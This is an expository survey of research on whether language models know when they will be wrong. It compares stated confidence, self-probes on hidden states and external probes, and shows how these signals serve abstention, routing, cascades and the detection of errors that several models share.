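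Yes-or-no answers make it hard to see whether two models agree about difficulty. Suppose ten questions run from easy to hard, and a cautious model says yes to the easiest four while a bold model says yes to the easiest eight. They disagree on four questions, and the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.41, even though both rank the questions in the same order and differ only in where they stop saying yes.

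Moran and Whiting used tetrachoric correlation to separate the order from the stopping point. This method treats each yes or no as the result of comparing a hidden, continuous score with a threshold, and estimates how strongly two models' hidden scores are correlated. The correlation would be close to 1 for the cautious and bold models. Factor analysis then looks for a few underlying scales that could explain the correlations among all the models.

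On SQuAD, one scale accounted for 55% of the variation in the hidden scores. The researchers conclude that, for factual questions, the models judge difficulty similarly and differ mainly in their thresholds. A model's tendency to answer yes was also partly consistent across benchmarks, and Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident.

"One scale" is an approximation, because a second scale accounted for another 29% on SQuAD, and on LegalBench the first two scales were nearly equal, at 36% and 31%. Moran and Whiting attribute part of the second scale to models that say yes, or no, to almost everything, since those models' answers contain little information about order. They treat the results on the mathematics and programming benchmarks as exploratory, because the pattern was less clear there and the method's assumptions did not hold.

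The shared scale was also a mediocre guide to actual difficulty. On SQuAD, it had a correlation of 0.59 with a similar scale based on which questions the models got right. Excluding questions on which the models were nearly unanimous in either confidence or correctness lowered the correlation to 0.23. Some drop was expected, because excluding the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of difficulty, but much of the agreement between the scales evidently came from questions that almost every model or almost no model could answer.

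### When one model is more confident than another

A shared scale doesn't rule out a self-specific signal, which could be in the variation the scale doesn't explain. Moran and Whiting therefore compared the models in pairs, to test whether a model that predicts it can answer a question, such as the one about Varga, does better on it than a model that predicts it can't. For each pair, they computed Kendall's τ, which is positive if the more confident model tends to do better, negative if it tends to do worse, and zero if there is no relationship.

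The test is closely related to the swap test. If covariance replaces τ as the measure, the comparison splits into two parts:

pairwise score = (A's confidence with A's results + B's confidence with B's results) − (A's confidence with B's results + B's confidence with A's results)

A model's confidence counts as specific to that model only to the extent that it tracks the model's own results better than it tracks the other model's. If the models are equally accurate and their confidence reflects only how hard the questions are in general, the two parts cancel out.

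The average τ was slightly but detectably above zero on SQuAD (0.037) and on Omni-MATH, the harder mathematics set (0.025). To see how high τ could have been, the researchers recalculated it after matching A's confidence and result on one question with B's on a different question chosen at random. This preserved the link between each model's confidence and its own results but removed any difficulty the two models shared. The real τ was well below this recalculated value on every benchmark except MATH, the easier mathematics set. Most of the models' ability to predict their own correctness therefore extended to other models' correctness too.

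Even the small positive scores may not require self-knowledge. If B always says no and always fails, every term that involves B is zero, and the pairwise score is just the link between A's confidence and A's results, including any effect of general difficulty. Two models of unequal accuracy can therefore have a positive score even if neither has any self-knowledge. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the average τ fell to about zero on every benchmark except MATH.

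The disappearance is the strongest part of their case, but a yes-or-no answer is a coarse measure of confidence. If one model is 95% sure and another is 60% sure, both answer yes, and the comparison treats them as equally confident. A weak self-specific signal could change these percentages without changing many answers. The self-probes of Ashuach and colleagues had a small advantage on factual questions on which two models differed, so the hidden states may contain information that yes-or-no answers don't express.

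The altered benchmarks could also have made confidence look more similar across models than it is. Without its passage, a SQuAD question such as "Who led the expedition?" may not have a definite answer. Any capable model can detect that, so such questions make the models' confidence more similar. Moran and Whiting acknowledge that removing the context probably made some questions ambiguous. They also collected only one judgement per question from each model in this part of the study. Their newest models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, now have more capable successors.

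### The consensus as a predictor

If models mostly share a sense of difficulty, averaging their judgements should produce a better estimate than one model can give. To test this, Moran and Whiting picked one or two typical models for each benchmark and asked each one the same confidence question 20 times. The share of yes answers was the model's own estimate. The consensus estimate was the average of every model's single yes-or-no judgement about itself. A third estimate came from a logistic regression on simple features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as length and words like "maybe" and "stuck".

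The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the chosen model answered correctly.

| Benchmark and model | Own repeated judgements | Consensus | Features of question and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| LegalBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
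| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

The consensus beat the model's own judgements in six of the seven rows and was about equal in the other. The models in the consensus were estimating their own ability to answer, not Haiku's, yet their average predicted Haiku's results much better than Haiku's own estimates did.

However, the consensus has advantages unrelated to self-knowledge. Averaging many judgements reduces noise, and many of the other models are more capable than Claude 3 Haiku and may recognise hard questions more reliably. GPT-4o's own judgements on SQuAD were only 0.02 behind the consensus. Even when a model's judgements predict less well than the consensus, they could still contain information that the other models' judgements lack. A more direct test would add the model's own judgements to the consensus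 and check whether the prediction improves.

The simple classifier had a different advantage because it learned from answers already marked right or wrong. On LegalBench it scored 0.788, while Gemini's own judgements were slightly worse than chance. With only the question's features, the classifier scored 0.662, so Gemini's reasoning contained useful information that its yes-or-no judgements didn't reflect. On every benchmark, longer reasoning about confidence was associated with wrong answers. But this information is in the written text, so it isn't available only to Gemini.

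### Solving the problem to find out

MATH was the exception to most of these results. The average τ was 0.072, with several pairs above 0.3, and it didn't shrink when Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy. At first sight, each model's stated confidence seems to reflect which mathematics problems that particular model could solve.

The researchers then divided the models by whether their developers had trained them to reason at length. Nearly all the signal came from pairs with one reasoning model and one other model, where the median τ was 0.129. The signal wasn't statistically significant in pairs of the same type. Reading the responses, the researchers found that the reasoning models often solved the problem when asked whether they could, and based their confidence on the result.

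To measure how common this was, they built a detector that counts a response as an attempted solution if it shows at least three of five signs: phrases that lead to a result, mathematical notation, words such as "substitute", numbered steps, and a length of more than 120 words. They checked a sample by hand but had no definitive labels, and describe the boundary between attempts and other responses as fuzzy. The reasoning models attempted solutions much more often than the others.

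Moran and Whiting say that the missing signal among pairs of reasoning models is to be expected if both models are computing rather than introspecting. But if A's attempt fails and B's succeeds, B should be more confident than A, so attempts should produce a positive τ between two reasoning models as well. The signal may be missing because most of the models were overconfident on mathematics problems in general, which would leave few problems on which one said yes and the other no. A stronger test would stop the reasoning models from working on the problem before they state their confidence, and see whether the signal disappears.

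Whether an attempt counts as self-assessment depends on the purpose. Moran and Whiting's definition excludes attempts because they were looking for a sense of one's abilities that doesn't involve exercising them. A person asked whether they can work out 17 times 24 in their head may well answer by doing it. They would then be reporting a success rather than a feeling that they could succeed.

For a user, the model's attempt at the problem may serve as well or better. It is evidence about this particular model, because another model could get a different result on the same problem. It also works in mathematics, where probes that use only the question do poorly. But an estimate that requires solving the problem can't save the computation needed to solve it, and an attempt can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

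### Choosing whether to answer

Stated confidence might also understate what a model can do with its own uncertainty. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) had models play a game instead of rating their confidence. A model first answers a set of questions so that Ackerman knows which ones it gets right. In the game, it sees how a fictional teammate did on other questions, then chooses whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many right answers as possible. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should hand over the questions it is likely to get wrong.

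Models could also pass on questions that merely look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as the question's topic and length and, for some models, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, the correlation between a model's decisions and its earlier results was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better. Decisions correlated more strongly with how evenly the model had spread its token probabilities over the answer options, at nearly 0.5 for the best model.

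Signs of difficulty in the question often influenced the decisions at least as much as the model's own uncertainty did, and models sometimes misused them. Several models passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

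Some of the poor results reflect the models' willingness to pass rather than their knowledge. In an earlier report on the game, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, eight of 11 models improved their accuracy on multiple-choice science questions by passing, but only two did on short factual ones. Yet on both kinds of question, most models' choices to pass or answer were related to their earlier results. Some models passed too often or too rarely to benefit.

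These results are compatible with the findings of Moran and Whiting, because the controls mostly accounted for what people find hard. A question can be easy for people but hard for language models in general, and the controls wouldn't remove this difficulty. The correlation of 0.3 may therefore partly reflect a signal that the models share. Controlling for whether other models had answered correctly would have been a better test of whether a model has knowledge specific to itself.

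Ackerman's second game is closer to the work of Binder and colleagues. A model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, without being shown the answer, and is asked for a different one. To succeed, it has to anticipate what it would have said. Many models changed their answers more often than after a neutral prompt claiming that the answer had been lost. But even the best did so only about half as much as they should have, and some may have succeeded by answering more randomly. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, none of the alternative explanations Ackerman tested could account for the results on both question sets. So some models may have a limited ability to anticipate their own answers without special training, although this game doesn't require them to judge whether those answers are right.

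### Hesitation on problems that a model gets right

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, asked whether one model's uncertainty about a problem predicts how many other models will fail on it. They used eight models and two sets of competition mathematics problems, HARP and E2H-AMC. For each model, they defined a problem's difficulty as the share of the other seven models that got it wrong.

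One signal was how often a model's answers disagreed across seven versions of the same problem, including a translation into Chinese and a dialogue between two characters. Other signals were semantic entropy, the length of the solution, and the average spread of the token probabilities. The table gives rank correlations with difficulty. The last column averages over both datasets and covers only the problems that the model itself got right.

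| Signal | E2H-AMC | HARP | Correctly solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between rewordings | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.486 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.437 |
| Solution length | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.535 |
| Spread of token probabilities | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.142 |

Qwen3-8B correctly answered a problem about complex numbers that three-quarters of the reference models got wrong. When Bao and colleagues reworded the problem, Qwen3-8B gave the right option twice and a wrong option three times, and its other two responses contained no usable answer. Its uncertainty reflected the problem's difficulty for other models, even though its original answer was right.

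A signal that rises with general difficulty is only partly useful for judging whether Qwen's answer is correct, because it will cast doubt on Qwen's correct answers to some hard problems. The signals may also contain information specific to Qwen. A correlation of about 0.5 with general difficulty leaves most of their variation unexplained, and Bao and colleagues didn't test whether the unexplained part predicts Qwen's own mistakes. Some of it is noise in the measure of difficulty, because estimates of difficulty from two halves of the reference group had a correlation of only 0.519 on the HARP problems.

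### Explanations that fit the model that wrote them

More favourable evidence for self-knowledge comes from models' explanations of their answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. In a typical case, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses the first model's answer for a patient who differs in only one or two respects, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.

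The researchers measured an explanation's gain as the share of the predictor's errors that it removes. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. They then replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain, own explanation | Gain, another model's explanation | Difference in points |
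|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

Every family's own explanations were more useful, and the differences were statistically significant. (The published differences don't always match the rounded gains.) Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. They add that access to a hidden chain of reasoning doesn't fully explain the advantage, since the Gemma models don't produce one and still had an advantage.

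This is an easier test for the model than the one Binder and colleagues used, because the other model had learned nothing about the first model's behaviour and was explaining its own answer. If GPT-5 gives more weight to a patient's age than Claude does, their explanations will differ, and each will better fit the model that wrote it. Another model that had learned from GPT-5's past answers might have picked up the weight on age and written an equally useful explanation. Even without that information, the other models' explanations provided 88 to 95% of the gain.

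The explanations also concern what a model will do, not whether it is right. A model could accurately explain that it relies heavily on age, even if doing so is a mistake. In an initial experiment, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations tended to be more useful when the model stated higher confidence. This links stated confidence to the model's predictability, which fits the earlier finding that stated confidence tracks commitment to an answer more closely than correctness.

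Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. This happened in about 6 to 15% of cases for ten of the models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve.

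## What self-specific knowledge adds to abstention, calibration and routing

The value of a self-specific signal depends on how an engineer uses the score. In the earlier example of 100 questions, models A and B are both right on 60 and both wrong on 20, and each is right on 10 that the other gets wrong. Suppose a shared signal identifies only the 20 questions that both models get wrong, while perfect self-knowledge identifies all 30 that A gets wrong. These are limiting cases, and real signals are less clean.

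### Calibration and abstention

Calibration only requires scores to match how often answers are right. With the shared signal, A's answers to the 20 hopeless questions get a score of 0, and the other 80 get 0.875 because A is right on 70 of them. These scores are perfectly calibrated, as are the scores of 1 and 0 that perfect self-knowledge would give. A score of 0.7 on every question is also perfectly calibrated, though it uses no information about the individual question. An engineer who only wants to know how many errors to expect in a batch of answers therefore doesn't need self-knowledge. The Brier score also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones. It is 0.21 for the constant score, 0.0875 for the shared signal and 0 for perfect self-knowledge.

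Abstention depends on how the answers are ranked, so a self-specific signal helps only where it changes that ranking. With the shared signal, A answers 80 questions and gets 87.5% of them right. With perfect self-knowledge, it answers 70 and gets them all right, because it skips the 10 questions that only B can answer. How much this matters depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The table gives A's total score when a right answer earns 1 point and A abstains wherever answering would lose points on average.

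| Cost of a wrong answer | No signal | Shared signal | Perfect self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| 3 | 0 | 40 | 70 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

Self-knowledge adds 10 points to the score from the shared signal alone when the penalty for a mistake is small. When the penalty is 9 points, self-knowledge adds all 70 points, because abstaining is then better than giving an answer with an 87.5% chance of being right.

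### Routing and voting

Routing means choosing which model answers each question. If the system must always answer, the shared signal doesn't help it choose, because A and B don't differ on the questions it detects, so accuracy stays at 70%. Perfect self-knowledge raises accuracy to 80%, since A can answer the 70 questions it gets right and pass the other 30 to B, which gets 10 of them right.

Routing requires information about where the models differ, but that information doesn't have to come from the models' self-knowledge. Suppose the 10 questions only A gets right are all about chemistry, and the 10 only B gets right are all about football. Anyone with the models' past results could reach 80% by sending chemistry to A and football to B. Self-knowledge is necessary only where an outsider can't learn a pattern in the mistakes that one model makes and the other doesn't.

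A shared signal is also more useful when one model is stronger and more expensive than the other. The router can save money by sending easy questions to the cheaper model, and to do that it mainly needs an estimate of each question's difficulty.

Weighted voting needs the same information as routing. If models err independently on a yes-or-no question, the best weight for a model with probability p of being right is ln(p / (1 − p)). A model that is 90% likely to be right gets a weight of 2.2, and one at 60% gets 0.4. If confidence reflects only shared difficulty, all the weights rise and fall together, and the winner is usually the same as in a simple majority vote. Moran and Whiting found that the more confident of two models was hardly more likely to do better, and they concluded that confidence-weighted routing rests on a false assumption.

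### How much a real self-probe would add

The measured advantages of self-specific knowledge are much smaller than those in the limiting cases. The self-probes of Ashuach and colleagues beat external probes by a few hundredths of AUROC, and only on factual questions where two models disagreed. This overstates the practical gain, because nobody knows beforehand which questions the models will disagree on.

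For abstention, the score has to rank all of A's answers together. AUROC compares each of A's 70 right answers with each of its 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The models disagree on both questions in only 100 of those pairs (10 × 10). If a self-probe's AUROC is 0.05 higher than an external probe's on those 100 pairs and the same on the rest, its overall AUROC is only about 0.002 higher.

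The premium gap on the full test sets is therefore a better guide to abstention. An engineer would use each model's best layer, where the gaps on factual questions ranged from −0.012 to 0.031. Only two of the 12 gaps were statistically significant leads for the self-probe, both with Gemma as the target. For comparison, a lead of 0.07 let Terven and colleagues' selector answer 11 percentage points more of the trivia questions than recalibrated P(True) did, with fewer errors. A lead of 0.02 or 0.03 could be useful, but three of the four models didn't have one.

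Routing between two models affects accuracy only on the disagreements, because either choice gives the same result on the other questions. The self-probes were barely better than chance on the disagreements, with AUROCs of at most about 0.59. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.59 and a well-placed threshold would pick the right model for about 56% of the disagreements. In the example, that is 11.3 questions out of 20 instead of 10, which raises accuracy from 70% to 71.3%. Adding a self-probe on B might bring it close to 72%, still far below the limit of 80%.

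### Routing by a model's own hidden states

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, distinguishes systems that choose a model before any response is generated from systems that evaluate a response first. Cascades are usually in the second group. A cheap model answers, and a stronger one takes over if the answer's score is too low.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, built a router of the former kind from self-probes. It had five options: two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. For each option, a probe read the hidden states after the question and estimated the chance of success. The router then picked the option with the highest value of

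estimated chance of success − λ × cost

where λ sets how much the cost matters. In the comparison below, the outside router estimates success from text embeddings. The agreement method has every option write five answers and prefers the one whose answers agree most.

| Method, on 5,000 MATH problems | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort, every time | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Outside router | 92.0% | $38.60 |
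| Agreement among each option's own answers | 92.4% | $77.88 |
| Self-probes, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Self-probes, ignoring cost | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect choice | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The self-probes matched the most expensive option for less than a third of its cost. On GSM8K, routing added little, because always using the cheaper of the two 7-billion-parameter models gave the same 94.5% as the router at about the same cost. On AIME 2025, the self-probes scored 86.7% for $0.86 and the outside router scored 80.0% for $0.95, but the gap is only two problems out of 30.

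These results are stronger evidence for the value of hidden states than for the value of self-knowledge. The outside router received only text, and the published table gives only one setting for it, at which it sent 94% of the MATH problems to the most expensive option. A router given another model's hidden states might have saved as much.

The probes also seem to get worse as models reason for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, their average AUROC on three mathematics sets fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. Most of this drop comes from AIME 2025, where the AUROC at high effort is very unreliable because the model made only two mistakes. On a set of nearly 3,000 competition problems, which gives firmer evidence, the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

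### Routing by another model's hidden states

In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) ran the missing comparison. They predicted the correctness of nine models from the hidden states of six open ones, using questions from MMLU-Pro, a programming benchmark and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The six open models were among the nine, so the correctness of each was predicted both from its own hidden states (a self-probe) and from those of each of the other five (external probes).

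| Target | AUROC, own hidden states | AUROC, best other model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.826 | 0.886 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.804 | 0.862 |
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 0.750 | 0.883 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 0.856 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.890 | 0.892 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.886 | 0.883 |

For five of the six target models, the probe that best predicted correctness used another model's hidden states. Qwen3.5 122B was the best source for every target, including itself, so its hidden states may just represent questions better. Averaging over all source-target pairs removes that effect, since every model then counts equally as a source and as a target. The average AUROC was 0.835 for probes on the target's own hidden states and 0.838 for probes on another model's.

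This doesn't rule out a small self-specific signal. The three benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, so a probe can do well just by recognising which one a question comes from. When Varshney and colleagues left Humanity's Last Exam out of the training data and tested their router's predictions on it alone, the average AUROC was only 0.637. They also compressed each hidden state to 100 numbers before fitting the probes, which could have removed a weak signal.

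Hidden states from other models were enough for useful routing. In a pool of 11 large models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model answered 65.4% of the questions correctly, and a perfect router would have reached 89.3%. A router that used only other models' hidden states beat the best single model by 10.9 percentage points, or 46% of the possible gain. The best router that used only the text beat it by 8.3 points. In the pool of nine models, the two approaches gained only 1.2 and 1.1 points, partly because all nine models already answered more than half of the questions correctly.

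Routing on the prompt's text alone doesn't always help. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested several routers on a pool of 15 models, where the best model scored 92.3% and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%. One simple classifier captured 9% of that possible gain, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Two others did worse than always using the best model, and a language model asked to choose picked that same model every time. Chen concludes that the prompt gives little information about which model will be right when strong models disagree. But the routers may also have had too little data to learn from, since Chen had only 480 questions, while Varshney and colleagues had more than 9,000 for their 11 large models.

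### Cascades that rely on a model's own confidence

A model's own confidence can be enough to run a cascade. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Ramirez and colleagues in which simple confidence measures compared well with trained routers at sending harder questions to stronger models. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested a cascade with a self-probe, but applied the probe to the question before the small model answered. The cascade matched the larger model's accuracy of about 91% on MATH at 17% lower cost.

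*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* describes a failed cascade that used agreement among 50 sampled answers to each question as its confidence score. On 77% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate overall, and always using it was better than routing between the two models by agreement.

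Part of the problem was that the larger model did no better than the smaller one on these questions. A low score from the first model indicates only that it may be wrong, and the second model may be wrong too. In the example of 100 questions, A would send 30 to B if it had perfect self-knowledge, but B would still get 20 of them wrong.

### Practical costs

When two estimates are about equally accurate, cost can decide between them.

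| Estimate | Access to the target | Marked answers needed | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-probe | Hidden states | Hundreds to thousands | Almost none |
| External probe | Answers only | Hundreds to thousands | A second model reads the question |
| Correctness model | Answers only | About 10,000 | A second model reads the question, and usually the answer |
| Stated confidence | Answers only | None, or a few hundred to recalibrate | A short extra reply |
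| Repeated sampling | Answers only | None, or a few hundred to recalibrate | Several more answers |

Most users of commercial models cannot use self-probes because they lack access to hidden states. Developers and people who run open models have that access, and for them a self-probe adds almost no computation. The target computes its hidden states anyway, and applying a linear probe takes one multiplication per entry and a sum.

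The extra model need not add much expense or delay either. In the pool of 11 large models, reading each question with Qwen3.5 35B added 0.8% to the cost and about half a second to responses that took 64 seconds on average. The correctness model of Xiao and colleagues, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, took 0.125 seconds per answer, compared with 2.6 seconds for the larger Qwen3-32B when it was prompted with past examples and allowed to reason. A half-second delay matters more in a voice assistant that normally replies in one second, and someone still has to host the extra model.

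An engineer needs new marked answers, which are often the largest expense, to refit either kind of probe whenever the developer changes the target. The new probe may also work less well. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted separate probes to four versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and the AUROC on MATH was 0.77 for the base model, 0.85 for the mathematics version, 0.84 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.74 for the reasoning version. A correctness model trained on many targets needs less upkeep, since the one Xiao and colleagues built also worked on models outside its training data. Engineers still need new answers to confirm that its probabilities are accurate.

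A self-probe can therefore be the better choice even if it predicts no better than another model would. It suits a developer who runs one model, already has its hidden states and wants it to abstain before writing anything. The developer doesn't have to send questions outside the system or maintain a second model. For the most capable model available, there may also be no stronger model to predict its correctness.

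A router that uses self-probes has to run every candidate on every question, so with ten candidates it needs all ten loaded. An outside model can process the question once and estimate how likely each of the ten is to answer correctly, including those whose hidden states are not available.

### When every model is wrong

A router can only choose among the answers that the models give. Chen therefore sets a simple ceiling:

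highest possible accuracy = 1 − β

where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. In the example, β is 20% and the ceiling is 80%. The same limit applies to votes and cascades, however good their confidence scores are. Abstaining can avoid these errors, but choosing another model can't.

With three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine β, though people often use them to judge whether combining models will help. Suppose three models each get 50 of 100 questions wrong, and each pair shares 25 of those errors. If all three fail together on the same 25 questions and each fails alone on 25 others, a perfect router would score 75%. If each pair shares a different 25, at least one model is right on every question, and a perfect router would score 100%.

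All 67 models in Chen's larger pool missed the same 17 of 330 MATH problems (5.2%), while a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all miss 2.3%. Some of the 17 may have had faulty reference answers, which would look the same as a mistake shared by every model.

A majority vote across models can score well below the share of questions that at least one of them answers correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the models share.

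*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but that doesn't as easily explain why the models' errors are more correlated than people's.

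Shared errors are dangerous for oversight because agreement looks like confirmation. If A and B give the same wrong answer to all 20 questions they both fail, they agree on 80 questions but are right on only 75% of those. Someone who checks A's answers against B's would miss 20 of A's 30 mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

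false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If A and B each accept 30 of 100 false claims and share 20 of them, the product p₁p₂ accounts for 9 of the shared errors, and the correlation of about 0.52 accounts for the other 11. Halving the correlation would still leave 14 or 15 shared errors. Making both models more accurate can therefore reduce shared errors more than lowering the correlation does.

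The test covered 15 open models and five datasets, and compared the models' stated verdicts with those of probes that read their hidden states. Probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of the false claims, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' own verdicts. Choosing models from different families didn't help much. With one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with another, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

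Some errors that two models share can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they are wrong about the same claim. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent, so this check can't detect the error.

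A self-specific signal would be especially valuable when two models accept the same falsehood, since neither can correct the other. Gorbett and colleagues trained detectors to find the false claims among those that two models both accepted. A detector that read one model's hidden states did as well as one that read both, and an ordinary probe for truth did better than either. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets, but performance fell to between 0.64 and 0.66 on new ones. The hidden states contain some trace of these errors, but Gorbett and colleagues didn't test whether a third model's hidden states contain it too. If two models have learned the same falsehood well, a self-probe may have no failed recall to detect in either.
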